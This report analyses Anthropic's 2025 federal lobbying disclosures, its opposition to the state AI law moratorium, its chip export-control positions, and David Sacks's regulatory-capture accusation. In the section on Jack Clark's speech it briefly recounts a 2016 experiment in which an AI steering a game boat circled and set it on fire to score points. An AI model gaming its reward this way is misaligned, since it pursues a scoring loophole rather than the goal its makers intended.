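# Anthropic's 2025 federal lobbying on the state AI law moratorium and chip export controls

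## What did Anthropic disclose about its federal lobbying in 2025?

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude artificial intelligence (AI) models, reported spending $3.13 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, more than four times the $720,000 it reported for 2024. Much of the interest in this spending comes from two policy disputes that year. Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on US states enforcing their own AI laws. House Republicans first put the moratorium into the budget bill H.R. 1. Anthropic also supported tighter export controls on advanced AI chips, the US rules that forbid some sales abroad and require a licence for others.

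The sums are public because the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires organisations and firms that lobby the federal government to register and report every quarter. A company with its own lobbyists makes an in-house filing, and each outside firm it hires files separately.

### What a quarterly filing contains and omits

The House and Senate offices that receive the filings explain the rules in the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). An organisation with its own lobbyists must register once it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For a hired firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from the client. A "lobbyist" is a paid person who makes more than one contact with a covered official for a client and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. Covered officials include members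 of Congress and their staff, the president, White House staff and political appointees in the agencies. Most career civil servants are not covered, so a company can discuss a rule with the agency experts who draft it without making a "lobbying contact".

The quarterly filing, form LD-2, is due about three weeks after the quarter ends. It gives one dollar total for the quarter, a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. For each general issue area, identified by a code, it lists the specific issues, the chambers of Congress and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists who worked on that area.

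The Clerk of the House's list of required contents does not include which side the filer took or how it divided its lobbying spending among subjects. The guidance's model entry for a client interested in environmental clean-up money names the bill, the title and "all provisions relating to environmental restoration", but does not state whether the client wanted more money or less. Filers have to state an interest only on the line for foreign entities, which a purely domestic filer does not fill in. The model wording for that line includes the outcome that the entity hopes for.

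The filings also have smaller gaps. They name the chamber or agency lobbied but not the official. If a chief executive flies to Washington for a single meeting, the cost counts toward the total, but the filing need not name the executive. Under the LDA's accounting method, the total excludes advertising that urges citizens to write to Congress. Campaign contributions go in a separate report.

### The amounts

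LegiList, a site that republishes lobbying records, gives the total from each of Anthropic's in-house filings.

| Quarter | 2025 | 2024 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (January to March) | $360,000 | $100,000 | 3.6 |
| Second (April to June) | $920,000 (amended from $910,000) | $150,000 | 6.1 |
| Third (July to September) | $1,010,000 | $220,000 | 4.6 |
| Fourth (October to December) | $840,000 | $250,000 | 3.4 |
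| Year | $3,130,000 | $720,000 | 4.3 |

Press reports match these numbers. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $3.1 million, and Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* gives $1 million for the third quarter and $840,000 for the fourth. Rounding can change each quarterly figure by at most $5,000 and the annual total by at most $20,000, too little to affect any comparison.

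Most of the growth came between the first and second quarters, when the total rose from $360,000 to $920,000. The in-house team seems to have doubled at about that time. The second-quarter filing lists past government posts for two of the four lobbyists it names, and the guidance requires that information when a lobbyist first appears. Anthropic also hired another outside firm in May. Spending peaked in the third quarter and fell by about 17 percent in the fourth.

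Anthropic submitted its original second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2025) on 21 July and an amended *Lobbying Report* (2025) on 1 August. Both list the same subjects, lobbyists and bodies contacted, so the amendment appears to have corrected only the amount, which rose by $10,000, the smallest step the form allows. Any total should include only the amended figure.

### The subjects, quarter by quarter

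Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025) reported that Anthropic talked to lawmakers in the first quarter about AI export controls, national security and procurement standards. They are very unlikely to have discussed the moratorium, since the quarter ended on 31 March and the House did not take up the proposal until May.

The *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter first lists H.R. 1's "provisions related to artificial intelligence", then "BIS-2025-0001: Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule and Export Controls". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, and its January 2025 Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. The remaining entries are cybersecurity, "U.S. Competition with China", a "Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework", government procurement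 of AI, appropriations, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards. A separate page covers "Energy Demands and Policy".

The Senate passed H.R. 1 without the moratorium at the start of July, so Anthropic's filings show lobbying on the bill only in the second quarter. The third-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2025) still lists the Diffusion Rule and adds the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to US buyers before selling them to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The act is listed as "S.Amdt. 3505 to S.2296", a proposed amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. The report also adds four of President Trump's executive orders, on AI education, permits for data centres, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and the export of American AI technology.

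This filing also covers the most issue areas of the year, seven compared with three in the previous quarter, but the added breadth provides little information. Under health, taxation and government affairs, the entire description is "Artificial Intelligence". The Clerk of the House asks for entries that let a member of the public understand the specific issue from the filing alone, and says that even a bill number by itself is not enough. A two-word entry under taxation seems unlikely to meet that standard. The guidance does not have the force of law, however, and filers face no obvious consequence for vague entries.

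The fourth-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) returns to two issue areas, computing and science, with an identical list under each. The list again includes the Diffusion Rule and the GAIN AI Act, now a standalone House bill (H.R. 5885). It adds the SPEED Act (H.R. 4776), a bill to shorten federal permitting, and a catch-all line that includes AI copyright, education, economic impacts, and "Legislation, Policy, and Research".

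The filings for the second, third and fourth quarters do not contain the word "moratorium" or "preemption", the usual term for federal law overriding state law. The only phrase in them that points to the moratorium is the one about H.R. 1, which is broader because the bill also contained money for AI work in federal departments. Anthropic's wording follows the guidance's model entry almost exactly, naming a bill and then the part of it that interests the filer, so there is no reason to read this as concealment.

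Anthropic's second-quarter filing shows that its lobbyists worked on the AI provisions of H.R. 1, but not which side they took. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said in late May that the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against a federal bill that would preempt state AI regulation. Their account is consistent with the filing.

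Inferring a company's position from a filing without such help can lead to serious mistakes. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress and lobbying, summarised the third-quarter filing and described Anthropic's strategy as securing "infrastructure access and export flexibility". But Anthropic publicly supported tighter limits on chip exports. The entry "Export Controls" is equally compatible with either aim.

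### The bodies contacted

All three filings list the House, the Senate, the White House Office and the Commerce Department. The second-quarter filing also lists the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. The third-quarter filing lists the Energy and Interior departments instead of that office, and adds the order on data-centre permits to the lobbying subjects. The fourth-quarter filing lists neither department.

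The form lists the government bodies lobbied for each issue area, so it sometimes shows which bodies Anthropic lobbied on a particular subject. In the third quarter, the health entry lists only the White House Office, and the government-affairs entry lists only the House. But in the main AI entries, all the subjects, from executive orders to the GAIN AI Act, share one list of bodies, so the filing doesn't show whether Anthropic's lobbyists raised the GAIN AI Act with the Commerce Department or only in Congress.

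### The lobbyists and the outside firms

Anthropic listed four in-house lobbyists in the second and third quarters and added a fifth in the fourth. The group includes former aides to both Democrats and Republicans. Rachel Appleton, the first lobbyist Anthropic employed, had been counsel to Representative Derek Kilmer, a Democrat, and Democratic counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee before working in the Biden Justice Department, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Mary Croghan was a senior Republican committee aide, and LegiList records that she also worked in the housing department and the White House during Trump's first term. Leah Graham worked in the White House and the Commerce Department under George W. Bush. Jared Powell was chief of staff to Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican,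 and held a second House chief of staff post until April 2025. Brian Peters, who was added in the fourth quarter, had worked for Jay Inslee when Inslee was a Democratic congressman.

Three outside firms worked for Anthropic through most of the year. Legis1 gives the fees each had reported up to the third quarter of 2025:

- Aquia Group, $620,000 since March 2023
- Tower 19, $220,000
- Continental Strategy, $180,000 since May 2025

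Republican lobbyists founded Aquia and Continental Strategy, while Tower 19 has Democratic ties, as the Washington Examiner reports.

Aquia's filings show how little a firm may have to disclose. Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC* lists four of them, totaling $240,000, the latest from January 2026, with no government body named in any. Aquia's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the fourth quarter lists export controls, the GAIN AI Act, procurement standards and AI infrastructure, but names no chamber or agency. This is possible because the LDA counts research, planning and coordination in support of lobbying as lobbying activity, so a firm can earn reportable fees for advice while the client's own staff hold the meetings.

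Anthropic added two more lobbying firms late in the year. Fierce Government Relations filed a *Lobbying Registration* effective 1 November, with planned subjects including export controls, energy permitting and "America's AI Action Plan", the Trump administration's AI programme. Its six lobbyists included Patrick Clifton, a special assistant to President Trump from 2017 to 2019, and Jake Vreeburg, a former policy director to Representative Elise Stefanik, a Republican. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid filed a *Lobbying Registration* effective 17 December, covering "safety, development and use of artificial intelligence". Two of its four lobbyists list past government posts, all in Republican offices.

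Some of Anthropic's lobbyists knew the Republicans behind the moratorium, which the company opposed. McMorris Rodgers chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January 2025, and that committee drafted the moratorium a few months later. Powell and David Peluso of Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid had both run her office, and Sarah Burke of Aquia had been deputy staff director for the committee's Republican majority. The filings don't show whether Anthropic hired any of them for these connections, and it hired Peluso's firm long after the Senate had dropped the moratorium from H.R. 1.

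### Which total to use

Published figures for Anthropic's lobbying differ mainly because of how they count outside lobbying firms. The Washington Examiner gives $1.18 million for the third quarter of 2025 and $1.1 million for the fourth. Anthropic's in-house filings list $1.01 million and $840,000, which are lower by $170,000 and $260,000.

The Washington Examiner almost certainly added the outside firms' reported income to Anthropic's own totals. The newspaper does not explain its method, but its figure of just over $5.1 million for Anthropic's spending since 2023 is consistent with this. Anthropic's in-house filings for 2024 and 2025 come to $3.85 million, and the outside firms' fees through September 2025, in the Legis1 list, come to $1.02 million. Adding the unexplained $260,000 from the fourth quarter gives $5.13 million.

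Adding lobbying firms' reported income from Anthropic to Anthropic's own reported expenses counts the firms' fees twice. The Clerk of the House requires a company with in-house lobbyists to report all its lobbying expenses, "including all payments to retained lobby firms", whether or not those firms file their own reports. Suppose Anthropic pays Aquia $60,000 for a quarter's work. Aquia would report the $60,000 as income, and Anthropic would include the same $60,000 in its reported expenses.

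The in-house totals are therefore the right ones to use: $1.01 million for the third quarter, $840,000 for the fourth and $3.13 million for the year. A small doubt remains because filings do not itemise their totals, so outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic included the fees as the guidance requires. If it left them out, the higher figures would be more accurate. Nothing in the filings suggests that it did, and in both quarters Anthropic's total is several times the difference between the two figures, as expected if the fees are included.

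Amended filings can also lead to double counting. In its article on the hiring of Fierce, Legis1 puts Anthropic's in-house spending since March 2024 at $3.92 million and its combined spending at $4.94 million. The in-house filings up to September 2025 add up to $3.01 million. The $910,000 difference equals the amount on the original second-quarter filing, which the amended version had replaced. The combined figure therefore counts both that quarter and the outside firms' fees twice.

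## What did Anthropic seek on state AI laws and chip exports, and what happened?

Anthropic wanted Congress to leave state AI laws in force until a federal standard could replace them, and it wanted the government to make advanced chips harder for China to obtain. Congress dropped the moratorium on state AI laws. The Trump administration mostly made advanced chips easier for China to obtain until late 2026. The bills and rules that Anthropic lobbied on are listed in its filings, and the evidence for its aims comes from letters, articles and press reports.

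### How the moratorium worked

The House Energy and Commerce Committee published the moratorium in May 2025. For ten years after H.R. 1 became law, it would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term covered software whose scores, classifications or recommendations materially influence human decisions, including tools for hiring, lending and insurance.

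The moratorium exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, treated AI like any comparable technology, or carried criminal penalties. A general statute against fraud would probably have survived, but a civil law requiring AI developers to publish their safety tests would not have. The House text set no federal rules to replace the state ones. The House passed H.R. 1 on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

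Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. It allows only provisions with a real effect on federal spending or revenue, and a flat ban on enforcing state laws was hard to defend under that test. So Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to a $42 billion federal broadband programme. States that enforced AI laws would have lost access to funding. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what the procedure allows, asked for changes, and Cruz limited the condition to $500 million of new funding. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording still put existing grants at risk.

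### Anthropic's position and the case for the moratorium

Albergotti's report of 30 May for the news site Semafor was the first public sign of Anthropic's opposition. White House officials had complained about the company's lobbying at a recent meeting, according to one unnamed source, and staff working on AI policy had come to see it as an obstacle. Anthropic declined to comment.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against the moratorium in a New York Times article on 5 June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, so a ten-year freeze would stop states from acting for far longer than anyone could foresee. He added that because Congress had no federal plan, the country would have neither state nor national rules.

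Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Developers of the most capable models would have to adopt policies for testing them, publish how they planned to detect and reduce national security and other catastrophic risks, and disclose what they had done about the test results before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did much of this voluntarily, but Amodei wanted a legal duty because he thought companies' incentives to disclose might weaken as models grew more powerful. He accepted that a federal standard could override state laws once it existed, so his objection was to overriding them without one.

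Supporters of the moratorium said that fifty conflicting sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. They argued that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot afford lawyers to track every state's laws. Albergotti puts the number of state AI bills in 2024 at 600, of which 100 became law. But the number of bills is weak evidence of conflict, since many state laws cover narrow subjects, such as faked images in election advertising, and a company can comply with several at once.

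The argument against a patchwork of state laws supports one national rule better than it supports having no rule. Some supporters of the moratorium answered that Congress would act only if states were first blocked from regulating AI. Opponents expected a ten-year freeze to remove the pressure on Congress to act. Neither side had much evidence, though Congress's long failure to pass a general privacy law gave the opponents some support.

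### The Senate vote and the later attempts

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had the most influence on the outcome. Tennessee had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and Blackburn worried that the moratorium would threaten it and state child-safety laws. On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on both subjects, provided they did not unduly burden AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later and moved to strike the provision. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

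The margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition. Cruz and other Republicans who had supported the moratorium voted to strike it once it was clear that it would lose. The vote on the whole bill is a better measure. It passed 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, so losing even a few Republican senators over one clause would have defeated it.

House Republican leaders revived the idea in November 2025, when they tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. President Trump called publicly for a single federal standard. Members of both parties objected again, and the leaders gave up in early December.

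Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. Like Cruz's proposal, the order threatened states with the loss of some broadband money, in this case states with laws on that list. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so its effect depends on winning lawsuits, on states' need for the money, and on persuading Congress to legislate.

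Congress had produced several drafts by mid-2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on one by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that it applied to state laws on AI development, which makes it shorter and narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It was also part of a federal framework, which was closer to what Amodei had asked for, although a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

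Congress does not appear to have passed a preemption statute by the end of November 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested every federal move since the December order, was still arguing then that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### What Anthropic asked for on chips

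The Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, extended chip export controls beyond China to most of the world. It placed few restrictions on the United States and close allies (Tier 1) and strict ones on adversaries such as China (Tier 3). Most countries were in Tier 2, where the rule capped the number of advanced chips each could import. Small orders did not count toward the cap, so a buyer in a Tier 2 country could order up to the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence.

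Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April, "strongly supports" the rule and asks for three changes:

- Tier 2 countries with secure data centres should be able to get more chips by signing agreements with the US government. Countries at high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 US chips. They would align their export controls with US rules, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
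- The 1,700-chip threshold should be lower. Anthropic did not propose a figure and wanted the government's End-User Review Committee to set one.
- BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, should have more money for enforcement.

The first change would have loosened the rule for some countries. Anthropic's summary of the letter, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), explains the second as a response to smugglers who split their purchases into orders just under the limit. The company also asked the administration not to pause the rule while revising it, because Chinese firms were stockpiling ahead of the 15 May compliance date.

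Anthropic had made another request in March, when the White House invited ideas for its AI Action Plan. It concerned the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for sale to China and that existing controls did not cover. Anthropic (2025) called this a loophole. The H20 is worse than the H100 at the initial training of a model but very good at generating text. Text generation matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

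### How good was the evidence?

Anthropic argues that computing power largely determines an AI system's capabilities. If so, a country limited to older chips falls further behind each year, and Anthropic estimated that such a country's training costs could be ten times higher by 2027. The letter quotes the founder of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, who said that the embargo on high-end chips was the company's main constraint and that Chinese labs might need up to four times the computing power to get the same result.

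Some of the other evidence is weaker. The letter cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that American labs had increased their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021 and Chinese labs only threefold. But the US introduced its controls on these chips only in October 2022, so they cannot explain how the slowdown began.

Anthropic's smuggling examples also vary in strength. It mentions processors hidden in a false pregnancy bump, but the article it cites is about some 200 ordinary Intel processors for personal computers. Anthropic also describes 53,000 banned chips that went to China through South Korea for $12 million. That is about $230 a chip, compared with roughly $23,500 for an H100 by the letter's numbers, so these can hardly have been advanced AI chips. The strongest example is a case in Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud over servers that, according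 to Anthropic, contained Nvidia chips for DeepSeek.

Nvidia attacked the weak examples of smuggling that Anthropic had cited. On 1 May, a spokesperson told CNBC that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about electronics smuggled in baby bumps or alongside live lobsters. The company added that China had half the world's AI researchers and that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Anthropic turned out to be right that smuggling was happening. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

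Nvidia's economic argument was more serious. Controls cost American firms sales and give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which can use the money to improve. According to Anthropic's letter, Nvidia shipped about $12 billion worth of H20 chips to China in 2024, and Chinese firms had ordered another $16 billion worth before the restrictions of April 2025. Huang told an interviewer in 2026 that "to concede that market" was a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

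Anthropic answered that Chinese chipmakers were too far behind to fill the gap soon. Huawei's newest chip did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's, and only about a fifth of the units of an earlier Huawei chip came out of the factory free of defects. Anthropic conceded that Huawei could match Nvidia's complete systems by using much more electricity. How much this extra electricity use matters depends on how much power China can spare for data centres, which the letter does not discuss.

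### What the government did

Anthropic initially got the restriction it wanted on Nvidia's H20 chip. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling the chip to China, which in practice stopped sales. But in July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and few sales followed.

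BIS announced on 13 May, two weeks after Anthropic's letter and two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration also agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. One of Albergotti's sources said that Ben Buchanan, a former Biden official who was a main designer of the rule and by then advised Anthropic, had opposed the Gulf deal.

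Trump made a larger reversal in December 2025, when he said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026 to consider applications case by case, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. Amodei compared the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

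The GAIN AI Act failed in the same month, when the final defence bill left it out. The Senate had included it in its version of the bill, and press reports listed Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic among its supporters. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the act therefore addressed a problem that did not exist. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House backing.

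The H200 decision then tested Nvidia's argument that access to American chips kept China dependent on them. If that were true, Chinese companies should have bought heavily once Washington allowed it. Washington approved sales to ten companies, but Beijing held back import permission. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, when Chinese-made chips already dominated the market. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November.

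So by 2026 US permission to sell chips was not enough to keep China buying them, which counts against the idea that sales would hold back Chinese chipmaking. Nvidia's defenders can reply that years of controls had already convinced Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, and both points may be true. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

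US policy tightened again in November 2026. A new BIS rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, wherever it is, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of smuggling, but excludes qualifying US companies from them. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on exporting AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic had asked for restrictions on some weights, so the repeal of those controls went against its request.

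Congress may go further. Faisal reports that in early December House and Senate leaders were preparing to attach three chip bills to the next defence bill, and that Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law by 4 December. Huang's *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the committee now lists as a principle that America should get the most advanced chips first, which was the purpose of the GAIN AI Act.

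### What can be credited to Anthropic?

Anthropic was one of many opponents of the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, as did 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors. Unions, child-safety groups and musicians campaigned against it, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene also opposed it. These opponents had more influence over wavering Republicans than an AI company with former Biden officials on its staff. Blackburn's stated concerns were children and performers, not the catastrophic risks that Amodei wrote about.

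Albergotti predicted in May that the company's federal lobbying "probably won't make much of a difference", since the bill already faced major obstacles in Congress and the courts. He thought shaping the White House's executive orders would have been a better use of its effort. The vote fits the first part of that forecast. The December order gives some support to the second, because it let the White House pursue on its own part of what Congress had refused. Unlike the moratorium's other opponents, Anthropic could object from inside the industry, which made it harder to claim that all AI developers needed the moratorium. That may have helped slightly, but there is no good evidence that it changed any votes.

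The H20 restriction of April 2025 is the best candidate for a lobbying success on chips, since it came about six weeks after Anthropic's request. But the leaders of the House committee on China had asked for the same restriction in January, after DeepSeek's new model alarmed Washington, and officials were already considering it, so the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic's letter influenced the decision.

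The November 2026 rule resembles parts of Anthropic's 2025 letter, especially on remote access and smuggling through third countries, but its immediate causes were different. It appeared amid a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China, and BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Nvidia's influence is easier to trace than Anthropic's. Reuters links the easing of H200 controls to months of lobbying by Huang, who had personally brokered the arrangement with Trump.

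## Why did David Sacks accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, and does the charge hold?

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that would hurt smaller companies. The charge is weak in the case of SB 53, the California law at the centre of the dispute, because the law exempts most small developers, as Anthropic had asked. The charge fits chip export controls better, since Anthropic could profit from them directly, but Sacks did not mention them. Neither case establishes why Anthropic took these positions.

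### Who is David Sacks?

Sacks is a billionaire venture capitalist who worked at PayPal with Elon Musk and Peter Thiel and later co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. Trump chose him as "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. He was a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days' work a year, and remained a partner at Craft. The firm's investments include the defence contractor Anduril and Replit, which sells AI coding tools, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*.

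Federal law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so the White House gave Sacks ethics waivers. He sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and Musk's company xAI, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, as Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers". Sacks answered that he had sold holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars at a cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. "Ties to AI" could describe most software companies by 2025, so the number of investments is weak evidence of how much he stood to gain.

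### How the dispute developed

White House staff were already angry with Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Albergotti reports that officials at one meeting complained that the company had hired former Biden officials, naming Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra. Kelly had worked at Biden's National Economic Council, and Chhabra had coordinated technology policy at his National Security Council. Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years also annoyed White House staff.

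These hires later became part of the case against the company. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has said that Biden officials told his firm not to fund AI start-ups because the government planned to leave the technology to a few large companies. In March 2026, Sacks said Anthropic had since hired the officials behind that policy, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site. The claim about that plan rests on Andreessen's own account.

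The public quarrel began on 13 October 2025, when Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley (Clark, 2025). The speech compared people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only a pile of clothes, but Clark thought that people who look closely at AI will find "a real and mysterious creature". He was afraid partly because AI systems can pursue goals their makers did not intend. In a 2016 experiment, an AI system steering a boat in a video game kept driving in circles and setting the boat on fire because this scored more points than finishing the race. Clark also noted that AI systems had begun to write some of the code for their successors.

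Clark did not name a bill, but he wanted the public to force AI companies to disclose more, including economic data for people worried about jobs and details of misaligned systems for people worried about misalignment. But one passage gives Sacks some support. Clark said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and thought the best course was to tell far more people what the companies were worried about. He clearly expected public concern to produce stronger rules, though he said nothing about using them against competitors.

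Sacks replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark found the attack "perplexing" (eWeek, *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*). He told Sacks on X that working with start-ups had shown Anthropic the importance of a federal standard (Gizmodo).

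A week later, on 21 October, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, gave a longer answer. He made these points:

- Anthropic worked closely with the government. It had a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, offered Claude to federal agencies for $1, and supplied it on classified networks.
- The company had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and supported his efforts to expand energy supply.
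- It hired from both parties, as every large AI company did, and former Trump officials sat on its advisory council.
- It had opposed the moratorium but still preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws.
- It had backed SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, and the law spared start-ups.
- Tens of thousands of start-ups were its customers, so harming them would make no sense.
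- Chip sales to China threatened American leadership more than any single state law did.
- Claude was no more politically biased than rival models. Amodei cited studies from Stanford and from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank.

Amodei made the disagreement look smaller than it was. He attacked the sale of American chips to China without mentioning that the administration had agreed two months earlier to license such sales. His points on SB 53 and start-up customers answer the charge about competition, but much of the rest of his response addresses Anthropic's cooperation with the government instead.

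Amodei went to Washington on 4 December to repair relations, meeting administration officials and senators from both parties. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that they discussed AI policy and export controls, and that Anthropic called the talks "productive and substantive". The visit had no obvious effect on policy. A week later Trump signed the order Sacks had helped shape against state AI laws.

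### The argument behind the charge

The accusation depends on the idea that following a rule costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, because both need lawyers, tests and written reports. Suppose a rule costs every developer $2 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, so it would pay about 0.03 percent of its revenue. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would pay 20 percent, and might close. If Anthropic then won the start-up's customers, it could gain more than the $2 million it spent. Because frightened legislators pass stricter rules, a company in this position has a reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI.

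The reasoning applies to any large developer. Vice President JD Vance had suggested in Paris in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

If the argument were right about state AI laws, the largest companies should have welcomed them, but most opposed them. Michigan Public reports that OpenAI, Google and Andreessen's firm lobbied for months for the December order. Google could have absorbed compliance costs much more easily than Anthropic, since its revenue was about fifty times as large. Sacks's defenders could reply that Anthropic is a special case because it has built its reputation on safety and already does much of what such laws require.

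### SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks after Anthropic endorsed it. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only a handful of companies had reached. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the main duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and must not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

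Amodei says the law exempts every company below the revenue threshold and that Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption. He slightly overstates the exemption, since a smaller developer that trains a model at the same scale must still report incidents and publish basic information about it. But most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models and never come near that scale.

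The threshold removes most of the effect that Sacks described. The start-up with $10 million in revenue in the example above would pay nothing, and a company just over the line would pay 0.4 percent of its revenue, which is unlikely to drive it out of business. The law also measures size by revenue rather than money raised, so it is lightest on well-funded new laboratories with few sales, and a company trying to block future rivals would have wanted those laboratories fully covered. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product.

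The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation is also hard to defend, since states had passed many AI laws before the company endorsed SB 53.

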